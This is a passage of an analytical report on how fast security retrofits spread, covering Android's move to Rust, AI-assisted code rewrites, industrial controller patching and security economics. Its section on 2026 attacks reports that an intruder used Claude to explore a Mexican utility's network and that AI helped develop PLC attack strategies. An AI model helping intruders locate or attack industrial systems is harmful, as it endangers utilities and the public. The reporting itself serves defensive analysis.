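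### Why new code matters most

Google argues that an operating system can move to a memory-safe language without the great expense of rewriting most of its existing code, because flaws concentrate in new code.

Programmers keep finding and fixing flaws, so code contains fewer of them as it ages. Google models this as exponential decay, in which a fraction e^(-t/λ) of the original flaws remains after t years and λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. With the 2.5-year lifetime typical of Android and similar Google projects, five-year-old code retains e^(-2), or 14%, of its flaws, which makes its flaw density 7.4 times lower than that of new code. Google also used lifetimes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2022), a large study of open-source software, and found a density only 3.4 times lower, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about 4.1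 years. The half-life, λ ln 2, is 1.7 years for Google's projects and 2.8 years for the wider set.

For example, suppose a team introduces 100 memory flaws a year in its new code, and λ is 2.5 years. The stock of flaws settles at 250, because at that level people also remove 100 a year. If the team then writes four fifths of its new code in a memory-safe language, it introduces only 20 flaws a year. The stock falls to 124 after two and a half years and to 77 after five, a drop of 69%, even though nobody has replaced any old code.

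Google's simulation assumes a more gradual change. The code base doubles every six years, and new code moves to safe languages over ten years along an S-shaped curve. By the final year, the code base contains more unsafe code than before but far fewer memory flaws, because most of the unsafe code is old.

The decay depends on people continuing to look for flaws. A study of flaw lifetimes can include only flaws that someone has found, so its average leaves out those still hidden, just as an average of completed retrofits leaves out unfinished ones. A better search method could also turn up many old flaws at once. In a library that nobody maintains, there is no decay, and flaws stay until someone exploits them.

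### Android's record

Memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

The yearly count fell as well, from 223 in 2019 to an estimated 36 in 2024. Google extrapolated the 2024 figure from the 27 it had counted by that September's security bulletin. Assuming a constant rate of decline, the count halved about every 1.9 years (5 × ln 2 / ln(223/36)), although it rose slightly in 2023, a year with unusually many vulnerability reports.

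A half-life of 1.9 years is shorter than the decay argument alone would predict. Flaws with an average lifetime of 2.5 years would have a half-life of 1.7 years if nobody added more, but Android's developers kept adding C++. Something else must have helped, unless flaws had shorter lives than Google assumed. Google noticed that the results were better than its simulation and suggested that its parallel work to make the old C and C++ safer might explain this. A forecaster should therefore not credit the whole decline to the new languages.

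Most of the drop in memory errors' share of Android vulnerabilities came from a fall in memory errors, but part of it came from a rise in other kinds. If the 223 memory errors in 2019 were 76% of that year's total, Android had about 70 other vulnerabilities. The same calculation gives about 114 for 2024. Had that number stayed at 70, memory errors would have made up 34% of the 2024 total instead of 24%, so the rise in other vulnerabilities accounts for about ten points of the drop.

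The share of Android vulnerabilities that were not memory errors rose from 24% to 76% in five years. In the logistic formula, that gives a k of 0.46 a year and a 10-to-90 time of about 9.5 years. The curve predicts that memory errors would make up 17% of vulnerabilities in 2025, which is consistent with Vander Stoep's "below 20%". The 9.5 years is close to the 8 years for HTTPS in Firefox, but the HTTPS figure measures the spread of a protection across millions of independent sites, while the Android figure measures the results of one company's decision about its own product.

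Google was also unusually well placed to make this change. It could choose the language for new parts of Android, train its own engineers and pay for tools that let Rust work with existing C++. In 2024 it gave the Rust Foundation $1 million towards the same goal. Few owners of old C code could do this. Even so, most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, and the record of its flaws includes only those that people found.

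### How Rust affected the cost of development

Rust appears to have sped up Android developers, according to Vander Stoep's data, whereas security improvements usually slow developers down. Teams rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes. In a rollback, a team withdraws a change after accepting it, which disrupts everyone who has built on it. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review.

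Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, which rules out some obvious explanations for the differences between them. But teams chose where to use Rust, and a change to a new Rust component may be easier than one to an old, complicated C++ component. The difference in review time also widened sharply between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep tentatively attributes this to the team's growing experience. An organisation new to Rust would have to train its developers and accept slower work before it saw any gain.

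Even a modest productivity gain gives a development team its own reason to adopt Rust, whereas site owners adopted HTTPS mainly for their visitors' benefit. Because the team keeps much of the benefit, it can justify the switch to a manager who cares only about delivery dates. This applies to new code, however. A team with a working C program would have to spend a great deal to replace it before reviews got any faster.

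The security gain per line looks very large. Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory flaws per million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++ historically. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, which developers caught before release. Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to search it. But by Google's own figures for how long flaws last, people should already have found a good part of those in the Rust code, so its youth alone could hardly explain a thousandfold difference.

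The single flaw was a buffer overflow in an image-reading library. Android's memory allocator places inaccessible "guard pages" around some blocks of memory, and any attempt to exploit the flaw would have ended in a crash. About 4% of Android's Rust is in unsafe blocks, where such errors are still possible, so mitigations are still useful after the move to Rust.

### Linux, Windows and the request for roadmaps

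Google does not control most old C and C++ code. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system and of Android, has no single owner who could choose its language. Thousands of developers contribute to it, many employed by competing companies, and each part has maintainers who decide what to accept. Version 6.1, released in December 2022, added the kernel's first support for Rust. In early 2025 a maintainer objected to Rust code that used a part of the kernel he maintained. Linus Torvalds, who founded the project, replied that maintainers could keep Rust out of their own code but could not stop other developers from writing Rust code that used it.

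According to Vander Stoep, version 6.12 was the first Android kernel with Rust enabled and the first to include a Rust driver in production. It came about ten years after Rust 1.0. Nearly all of the kernel's tens of millions of lines are still C, so it remains in the early period before 10% adoption when measured by lines of code. It may be further along when measured by the share of new drivers written in Rust.

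Windows has a single owner, but hardware makers write many of its drivers, and customers run decades-old programs that depend on its exact behaviour. Microsoft has shipped some Rust in the Windows kernel since 2023. In December 2025, a job advertisement proposed eliminating the company's C and C++ by 2030 with the help of AI. The software engineering researcher van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, puts the amount at a billion lines and quotes the slogan "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." At that rate, the work would take one engineer about 83 years. Van Deursen admired the ambition but called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernise millions of lines in months. The engineer behind the advertisement then clarified that it described a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI.

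Governments tried to get the owners who were not adopting memory-safe code to start. In December 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries asked software makers to publish "memory safety roadmaps", which are plans for eliminating memory errors from their products (CISA, 2023).

The request gained a deadline in October 2024, when the first version of the guidance, published on the website of the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3), asked for roadmaps by 1 January 2026. CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) kept essentially the same date and called it dangerous for a product used in critical infrastructure to have no roadmap. The agencies said the roadmap should put the riskiest code first, such as code that faces the network or handles encryption, and suggested starting with new components, much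 as Google had done. They exempted products whose support would end before 2030 and described the document as non-binding.

Little seems to have happened at the deadline. In notes from May 2026, the developer tamnd found that several large companies had published progress reports mentioning roadmaps, that compliance was "voluntary and inconsistent", and that CISA had issued no overall count. These are one person's notes, not a survey, but the obvious way to contradict them would be an official count. Even full compliance would have produced only plans, which a company could publish on time and still take until the 2040s to carry out.

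Three weeks after the deadline, the US government also gave up a stronger means of influencing its suppliers. Federal agencies had needed a signed statement about secure development from software producers before using certain products. On 23 January 2026, the White House budget office ended that government-wide requirement and left each agency to set its own (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). The office's reasons included "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). The old rule did not require memory-safe languages, so ending it did not directly affect the roadmaps, but it did make a binding federal rule on memory safety look less likely. CISA had continued its own appeals until at least June 2025, when it and the NSA published further guidance on the obstacles to adopting memory-safe languages (CISA,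 2025).

### Rewriting old code with AI

Google's approach avoids rewriting because rewriting has been expensive. In 2026 several teams used AI agents to rewrite large programs in Rust for a small fraction of the usual cost.

The most relevant case is Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator originally chose Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists use-after-free errors and other memory faults that the team fixed in a single version, even though the team fuzzed the program continuously and ran a memory checker on every change.

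Sumner began by spending about three hours with Anthropic's Claude model on a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel on all 1,448. One copy translated each piece of code, and at least two others were given only the result and told to find what was wrong with it. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors. The agents fixed these, then worked on the code until it passed Bun's test suite on every platform, and Sumner merged it on 14 May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, but Bun is open source and Anthropic has shipped the Rust version in its own coding tool since June.

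GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, Stephen Toub, drove most of the work and spent roughly three weeks of his own time on it. The port took 128 separate batches of changes, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The team kept releasing new versions during the port.

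| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI usage cost | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one or two years |

In both projects the realistic alternative was to do nothing. Sumner writes that the team would never have stopped other work for a year to do the port by hand. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) likewise considers a rewrite of this size impractical before agents.

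But neither team started from C or C++. GitHub moved from TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, because it wanted speed and a runtime that other programs could embed. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar port at Microsoft from Python, which is also memory-safe. Only Bun left a memory-unsafe language, and it kept its existing C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine and its database. About 4% of Bun's new Rust is in unsafe blocks, many of which communicate with those libraries.

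Bun also had a large test suite that could run unchanged against either version, which much old C code lacks. The tests are written in TypeScript and make over a million checks. Sumner lists this suite first among the things that made it responsible to merge so much machine-written code. The tests still missed 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, the agents copied an existing mistake that could make the program write just past the end of a list. Bun's Zig builds for Mac and Linux had left out the check for this. Rust's release builds keep it, so the program crashed instead of corrupting its memory, which made the mistake much less dangerous.

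Without such tests, a team has to find out what the old program does before it can tell whether the new one does the same. Engineer's Codex points out that agents miss hidden behaviour in the old system. People can't easily make up for that by reading all the code. Toub's teammates reviewed the work at GitHub, but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. A rewrite also replaces code that has had years of fixes with code that has had none. Rust prevents most memory errors in the new code, but it doesn't prevent logic errors.

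The price of translation is no longer a good reason to expect a long delay. Bun's port cost about 31 cents per line of Zig, and at that rate Microsoft's billion lines would cost about $310 million in AI usage, which the company could afford. For well-tested programs with an active owner, 2026 may be the year when fixing old code became cheap. A C library with few tests and no active maintainer still needs someone to work out what it should do, check the new version, and persuade the makers of every product that contains the old one to switch.

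## Timing repairs in industrial control systems

Owners of industrial controllers often wait months to patch them, and sometimes never do, because patching can mean stopping a plant. Even a prompt patch may achieve little, because many controllers execute any command that reaches them over the network. Fixing that usually requires new equipment, so it takes much longer than patching.

### The stages of a patch

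A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and operates equipment such as pumps and valves. Staff watch and adjust the process through operator-screen software, which usually runs on Windows.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a PLC that a water plant uses. The researcher reports it to the vendor, the vendor writes a fix, and the vendor or a government agency publishes an advisory. The plant's engineers then test the patch, wait for a planned outage and install it. Published measurements cover only some of these stages:

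| Stage | Measured time |
|---|---|
| Vendor writes a fix | About 150 days on average, for flaws from 2015–2016 |
| Advisory appears | No average; over 90 days in several cases of active attack |
| Operator tests the patch | None found |
| Operator waits for an outage | None found; depends on the plant |
| Half of internet-exposed devices have the patch | About 60 days after disclosure, in a study from 2017 |

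SecurityWeek's *Average Patching Time for SCADA Flaws Is 150 Days* reports how long vendors took to patch operator-screen software, based on a study of hundreds of flaws by the security company Trend Micro and its Zero Day Initiative. The figure is now dated and covers only that kind of software. Some vendors released a patch within a week, while large ones such as ABB and GE took more than 220 days on average. These times were not unusual for software, as Microsoft, Apple and other makers of popular programs took just under 120 days and makers of business software took 189. If industrial repairs are exceptionally slow, most of the extra delay must come after the vendor releases a patch.

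The next delay is in telling owners what to do. Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial systems, has for years reviewed the security advisories issued for them. In 2017, 12% of the advisories offered neither a patch nor any other remedy, according to the company's *Industrial Control Vulnerabilities* (Wightman, 2018). Its figure for 2025 is about twice as high, at 25% in the blog post *Launched* (Dragos, 2026) and 26% in a press release (Dragos, 2026). The two years may not be strictly comparable, but the figures show no sign of improvement. In several investigations, Dragos told a vendor that attackers were already using a flaw and then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure.

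Operators have good reason to test a patch before they trust it. Wightman recounts that in early 2018, major vendors released patches that caused failures in their customers' systems. Wightman recommends a test network containing samples of the plant's critical equipment. Unlike a large manufacturer, a town with a single treatment plant probably can't afford one.

A patch for a PLC or similar field device generally has to wait for a plant outage. A bottling line might stop every weekend, whereas a refinery may run for several years between major shutdowns. An average wait across all plants would therefore be little help in forecasting the wait at any particular one.

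### The power grid's 35-day rule

The North American power grid is one of the few industrial sectors with a binding rule on patches, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets in its CIP-007 standard. At least once every 35 days, a grid operator must check for newly released security patches and evaluate which ones apply to its systems. Within 35 days of that evaluation, for each applicable patch, it must install the patch, write a dated plan to reduce the risk another way, or revise an existing plan.

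This rule sets no deadline for installing patches, although people sometimes call it a 35-day patching rule. A patch released just after one review can wait 35 days for the next review and another 35 for a decision. On day 70, the operator may adopt a plan that leaves the system unpatched and restricts access to it. The plan must include a timeframe, but the operator chooses it, and a senior manager at the same company can approve an extension.

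The rule covers systems that NERC classes as having a high or medium impact on the grid. It leaves out the many low-impact sites and most local distribution networks. Operators also have nothing to evaluate under the rule until the vendor releases a patch.

The rule prevents operators from ignoring a patch without leaving a record, which is useful to auditors. But evidence that operators comply with the rule doesn't show that they patch quickly.

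### How quickly owners install patches

The best-known measurement is in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (2017), by Wang, Li and colleagues. They used three years of scans by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to follow more than 100,000 exposed industrial devices. They compared software versions before and after a flaw was disclosed to see when owners upgraded, and adapted the Bass adoption model to forecast the remaining upgrades.

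The study exists in two versions that disagree on the main result, the share of devices that moved to a patched version within 60 days. That share is about 50% in the full article but under 30% in the short conference abstract. The full article is the better source because it sets out the data and methods behind its figure, but the difference is large enough that a forecaster should consider both figures.

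The simplest model assumes that owners patch at a constant rate. The unpatched share then decays exponentially, like the memory flaws in Google's model, and after t days it is 2^(-t/h), where h is the half-life:

- If 50% of devices have the patch after 60 days, h is 60 days.
- If 30% have it, h is 60 × ln 2/ln(1/0.7), or about 117 days. This is a minimum, since the abstract says "fewer than 30%".

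If the half-life of unpatched devices were 60 days, 0.02% would remain unpatched after two years (about twelve half-lives). If it were 117 days, 1.3% would remain. In either case, industrial patching would be almost complete within two years, by far the fastest of the repairs examined so far.

Other evidence makes the constant-rate model very hard to believe. In July 2019 Armis, a company that sells device monitoring, disclosed eleven flaws in VxWorks, an operating system used in many industrial devices. The model predicts that at most 5% of affected devices would still have been unpatched in December 2020. That month, Armis reported that 97% of the affected industrial devices it could see were unpatched. Armis benefits from alarming figures, and its customers' devices are not a random sample, but neither problem seems large enough to explain such a gap.

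The model probably fails because owners differ so much. Suppose attentive owners have 60% of the devices and patch them with a half-life of 23 days, and nobody ever patches the other 40%. Half of all devices would have the patch after 60 days, exactly as in the full article by Wang and colleagues, but 40% would still be unpatched after two years. Nobody could tell from a measurement at 60 days whether the population was heading for complete coverage or would stall like this one. The Firefox forecast for HTTPS was wrong for a similar reason, because it assumed that everyone would eventually adopt HTTPS.

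The scans also cover only devices reachable from the public internet. Those devices may belong to careless owners, which would make patching look slower than it is across all industrial equipment. But they may also be easier to restart than a controller deep inside a chemical plant, which would make patching look faster. Internet scans can't settle which effect is larger, because they don't detect well-isolated controllers.

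### Controllers that are insecure by design

Many industrial devices, by design, carry out commands without checking who sent them, which is a more serious weakness than the mistakes that patches correct. Modbus, a 1979 protocol that factories still use widely, has no way to verify the sender. This was reasonable when only people inside the plant could send commands.

A controller might have a faulty settings page that lets a stranger stop a pump, and also accept stop commands from any computer on its network. Once the operator installs the vendor's fix for the page, the controller counts as patched, but a stranger who gets onto that network can stop the pump as easily as before.

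Wightman estimates that 64% of the patches for industrial flaws in 2017 left some risk in place because the affected components were insecure by design. This appears to be a rough classification by component type, not the result of testing each patch, since the same percentage of flaws affected controllers, operator screens and engineering workstations, all of which the report treats as insecure by design. It still suggests that a forecaster who counts installed patches is measuring progress on the smaller part of the problem.

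The larger repair is to have devices verify who is giving them commands. It has its own four dates:

| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| Danger shown | 2000 |
| Fix existed | About 2008 |
| Fix became cheap | Not yet for old equipment |
| Fix became the default | Not yet |

The first date is that of an attack in Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, where a man whom the council had refused a job took control of its sewage pumps and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. A stricter forecaster could start in 2010, when researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The second date is the release of OPC UA, a protocol that lets industrial devices authenticate one another and encrypt their messages. Other secure protocols have appeared since.

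OPC UA shows that having a secure protocol available doesn't mean operators will use it securely. In *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, Dahlmanns and colleagues (2020) scanned the internet for systems running it and found security problems in the settings of 92% of them, even though the owners had already bought equipment with the secure protocol built in. About a quarter had no access control, and about a quarter had security functions turned off. Several hundred devices shared the same certificate, so one could pose as another.

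Security is worse across industrial protocols in general. In *Missed Opportunities* (2022), Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned for ten industrial protocols and found that only 6.5% of hosts used TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS. Among older protocols that had TLS added later, the share was 0.4%. Both studies cover only systems exposed to the internet, and owners who leave a system exposed may also neglect its settings. Even so, 0.4% is far below 10%, so this repair is still in its early wait.

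### How long replacement takes

Old controllers often lack the processing power or memory for encryption, so owners usually get authentication when they buy new ones. NIST's guide to industrial security gives a typical lifetime of 10 to 15 years for industrial components, compared with 3 to 5 for ordinary office computing. Some last much longer. Siemens introduced its S7-300 and S7-400 controllers in the mid-1990s, and attackers are now targeting both, according to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Siemens sold these lines for decades, so many units are newer than the design.

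These lifetimes allow a rough calculation. Suppose that from some date every new controller verifies its commands, and that owners leave this feature on. If controllers all last exactly 15 years and their ages are evenly spread, owners replace one fifteenth of them each year, so the 10-to-90 time is 0.8 × 15, or 12 years.

The 10-to-90 time is much longer if lifetimes vary. If owners replace a constant fraction of the remaining old devices each year, the secure share after t years is 1 - e^(-t/15), and the 10-to-90 time is 15 × ln 9, or 33 years. Real equipment probably falls between these two cases, since owners replace some devices on a schedule and others only when they break.

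| Average lifetime | All devices last equally long | Constant replacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8 years | 22 years |
| 15 years | 12 years | 33 years |

If new equipment changed at the start of 2027, a 15-year lifetime would put 90% coverage between mid-2040 and 2061. Even that starting date is optimistic, because the scans of OPC UA suggest that many owners would turn the protection off or never set it up. The five US agencies still have to ask owners to enable password protection on all Siemens S7 controllers, including the newer S7-1500 series.

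Vendors themselves increasingly recommend replacement. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) reports that 45% of advisories in 2024 and 2025 recommended a hardware upgrade as the remedy, and that 7.5% concerned products that vendors no longer support and will never fix. If the owner of such a product has no budget for a new one, a compensating control is the only remaining protection.

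### The case for leaving systems unpatched

An operator may be right to leave a known flaw in place until the next planned outage. Suppose an unplanned shutdown costs a plant $500,000 and a successful attack would cost $20 million. Stopping the plant to install a patch is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a successful attack before the planned outage by more than 2.5 percentage points. Any risk that the patch will break something raises that threshold.

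Few individual flaws come close to it. EmberOT counted 2,203 industrial flaws rated high or critical in severity in 2024 and 2025. Only 29 of them, or 1.3%, were in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The chance that someone will use a particular flaw against a particular plant is much smaller.

Dragos reaches a similar conclusion by sorting flaws by urgency. In the 2025 figures from its briefing for manufacturers, Dragos (2026) classes 2% of flaws as "now", meaning they need immediate action. Another 71% are "next", which operators can handle with compensating controls or at the next maintenance stop. The remaining 27% are "never". The company's blog post gives 3% for the "now" group, but its press release also gives 2%, the figure that makes the groups add up to 100%.

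Both companies sell monitoring products, which are worth more to a customer who can't or won't patch. Their figures also both rely on CISA's catalogue, which includes only flaws that somebody has caught attackers using, and attacks on industrial systems are easy to miss. Dragos says 30% of its incident investigations began with an unexplained problem in operations, and 82% of organisations have no clear criteria for when such a problem should lead to a cyber investigation. The 1.3% figure is therefore a minimum, and it also leaves out attacks that need no flaw, such as logging in with a password the owner never changed.

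The argument for delay is weaker when an operator considers many flaws together. An operator can install dozens of patches during one shutdown, and should weigh its cost against the combined risk of all the flaws they fix. A survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals by the training organisation SANS (2025) gives a rough idea of that risk. In the past year, 21.5% of organisations had an incident, and four in ten incidents disrupted operations, so roughly 9% of organisations suffered a disruption. For the plant with the $500,000 shutdown, an extra shutdown each year would pay for itself if it prevented about three in ten such disruptions.

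That is a demanding target for controller patches, because so many intruders come in through remote access. In 73% of the incidents Dragos has investigated, they had compromised a VPN or a "jump host" (a gateway computer that staff use to reach the industrial network). Patching and securing those gateways should therefore take priority. It is also easier than patching controllers, because an owner can usually restart a gateway without stopping production.

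Wightman had already recommended a similar order for 2017's flaws. Only 15% were in products at the edge of the industrial network that an attacker could use to get in. The report advises owners to focus patching on outward-facing systems and to restrict access to the controllers behind them, so that only approved operator and engineering stations can send commands. An attacker would then have to take over one of those stations to command a controller.

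This kind of isolation is the most common compensating control, and it can be much quicker to put in place than a new generation of equipment. But Dragos found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81% of its assessments in 2025. Organisations that hire Dragos may have worse problems than average, or they may care more about security, so the figure for industry as a whole could be higher or lower. Even so, many operators who cite network isolation to justify leaving a controller unpatched probably have gaps in that isolation.

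### Attacks on industrial devices in 2026

The case for delay also depends on attackers continuing to ignore most industrial flaws. Obscurity has helped protect this equipment, because intruders who knew office networks often did not know what a controller did or which one mattered. AI models can now supply some of that knowledge.

An early example is a January 2026 intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder showed no prior interest in industrial systems and little knowledge of them. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude model to explore the utility's office network, and Claude identified one server as a likely route to the industrial side. Attempts to get into that server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the industrial systems. Dragos concluded that current models add no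 new industrial attack capability but make industrial systems easier for an intruder to notice.

Seven months later, in August 2026, the US government issued a stronger warning. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA announced an active threat to Siemens controllers in the United States from attackers who were using AI to write their tools. The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools. They assess that the attackers are doing reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption. In September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) described tests in which Claude helped develop strategies for attacking PLCs of the kind that water utilities use.

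This weakens the argument from low exploitation rates, because those rates come from a period when industrial attacks took more skill. If AI makes it easy to turn a published flaw into a working tool, the share of flaws that attackers use could rise well above 1.3%, though no published count has shown this yet. Operators also have little time to react to the flaws that attackers choose. Dragos reports that one group was exploiting flaws in a widely used VPN product within 48 hours of their disclosure, whereas half of the industrial devices in the 2017 study still lacked a patch after 60 days.

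Many successful attacks still need no AI. In late 2023 and early 2024, a group linked to Iran compromised at least 75 Unitronics controllers, at least 34 of them in the US water sector. In 2026, attackers again targeted small utilities that had controllers on the open internet with default passwords. "It's very low-hanging fruit," Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at Dragos, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July 2026 alone. At least twelve states had reported such targeting.

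Changing a password costs almost nothing and does not require a vendor's patch. Yet more than two years after the first wave of attacks, attackers could still find new targets among utilities that had not changed their passwords or had not taken their controllers off the internet. Price probably did not hold these utilities back. Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that many utilities, especially small ones, lack the staff and resources to strengthen their defences. Some owners may not know their equipment is exposed, because an outside contractor set up the remote connection.

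The total number of exposed devices is uncertain. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), a joint study with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, puts it at nearly 20 million and reports a 332% increase in unique exposed devices and services. It counts devices "related" to industrial technology, probably a much wider category than controllers. The total is nearly 200 times the size of the sample Wang and colleagues drew from Shodan in the 2010s, and growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The figure is a sign that isolation is far from complete, but it does not measure how many machines an attacker could damage.

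### CISA's new patching deadlines

In June 2026 CISA changed the patching rules for US federal civilian agencies, partly because of AI. In CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive, the agency gives as one reason that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and its exploitation. The directive sets the urgency of each repair by asking four questions:

- Can the public internet reach the vulnerable system?
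- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

Depending on the answers, an agency has between 3 and 60 days to fix the flaw, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. For the lowest risks, it can wait until the system's next scheduled major upgrade. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, told providers in a notice that agencies must follow these timelines from 7 December 2026.

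The directive has little direct effect on industrial equipment because it covers federal information systems, while private companies and local governments own most of the country's factories, power plants and waterworks. Owners of critical infrastructure don't have to follow it, though CISA has "strongly encouraged" them to adopt the same approach, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals.

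Even organisations that want to meet such deadlines may struggle. According to Verizon figures cited by the security company Tenable, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. These figures cover computing in general, where patching rarely means stopping a production line.

The directive nevertheless reflects much of the industrial operators' case for delay. It lets agencies put off low-risk repairs, and an agency can change the deadline for a flaw by removing the affected system from the internet. The same approach would suit a small water utility, which may have no one who can test a controller patch within three days but could probably disconnect the controller in an afternoon.

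## Working out which incentives mattered

At the pace Firefox recorded in 2016 and 2017, HTTPS would take about eight years to go from 10% to 90% of page loads. Secure industrial protocols are still below 10% adoption about eighteen years after OPC UA appeared. Some of the difference is technical, since a website is easier to change than a controller in a pumping station. Much of the rest probably depends on who pays for a retrofit, who benefits from it, and who can impose it on everyone else.

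### Why firms underinvest in security

In their 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. One of their examples is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet they spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore argue that this was because British staff became careless, knowing that nobody would take complaints seriously.

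The party that could fix a flaw often doesn't bear the losses it causes. A computer owner might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping the disk, but not to stop one that uses the computer to attack somebody else's website. Moore and Anderson (2011) give the example of banks that encourage customers to bank online, which saves the banks the cost of branches but leaves customers with some of the resulting fraud losses.

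Buyers also can't see how secure a product is. Anderson and Moore borrow an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Only bad cars remain on sale, so the price falls to about $1,000. Similarly, a software maker that spends an extra year on security can't charge more for it if customers have no way to check the result. It may also lose the market to a rival that released earlier.

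Finally, some protections do little for early adopters until others adopt them too. Anderson and Moore point out that the security protocols SSH, which encrypts remote logins, and IPsec, which encrypts traffic between networks, avoided this problem because they were useful inside a single firm. Fax machines spread the same way, as companies first bought them to connect their own offices.

### An example of rational waiting

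Suppose 100 firms exchange payment instructions, and a new protocol protects an exchange only if both firms use it. Adopting the protocol costs a firm $60,000 and saves it $1,000 in fraud for every other firm that has adopted.

- If no other firm has adopted, a firm pays $60,000 and saves nothing.
- If 40 others have adopted, it saves $40,000 and is still $20,000 worse off.
- If all 99 others have adopted, it saves $99,000 and is $39,000 better off.

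Each firm should therefore wait until more than 60 others have adopted. The 100 firms would gain $3.9 million in total if they all adopted together, but none has a reason to go first. If customers bore half of the fraud losses, a firm could save at most $49,500, so it would not adopt even if every other firm had.

Suppose again that firms bear all the losses, and that a free tool cuts the cost of adoption to $10,000. Each firm would now adopt once 11 others had, but some firms would still have to go first. A law that forced 15 firms to adopt would lead the other 85 to follow. At the original cost, the same law would not be enough to persuade those 85. A software supplier that served 70 of the firms could create enough early adopters at either cost by switching the protocol on for its customers.

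This kind of waiting explains little about the three main retrofits. Browsers have supported HTTPS since the 1990s, so a site owner could protect visitors without waiting for other sites. A team can write Rust whatever its competitors do, and a plant owner usually controls both ends of the connection between a controller and an operator's screen. The main obstacles were that the repairs were expensive and disruptive, and that much of the benefit went to other people. Waiting matters much more for protocols that connect separate organisations.

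### Six conditions in the three retrofits

The three histories suggest six conditions that might speed up a retrofit:

| Condition | HTTPS | Memory-safe code | Industrial control systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, automatic fix | Yes, since free certificates with automatic renewal arrived in 2015 | Partly: cheap for new Android code, but programmers still have to write it | No: authentication usually requires new equipment |
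| A few firms can change the default | Yes: browser makers and hosting companies | Partly: Google can for Android, but nobody can for all C code | Barely: vendors control new models, but owners control installed ones |
| Benefit beyond security | Yes: search ranking and browser features | Yes for new code: faster reviews and fewer rollbacks | Little: a patched pump controller pumps no better |
| Legal or purchasing mandate | Narrow: card payments and US federal sites | No: agencies only asked for roadmaps | Narrow: grid operators must assess patches but can defer them |
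| Public incident | Yes: the Snowden disclosures in 2013 | Yes: the Morris worm in 1988 and many attacks since | Yes: Maroochy Shire in 2000 and Stuxnet in 2010 |
| Low cost of interruption | Mostly: a faulty switch breaks some pages for a while | Yes for new code, no for replacing a working program | No: patching can stop a plant |

All three retrofits followed serious public incidents, and none had a broad mandate, so neither condition explains why HTTPS was adopted faster. The other four conditions were all more favourable for HTTPS than for industrial systems, with memory-safe code somewhere in between.

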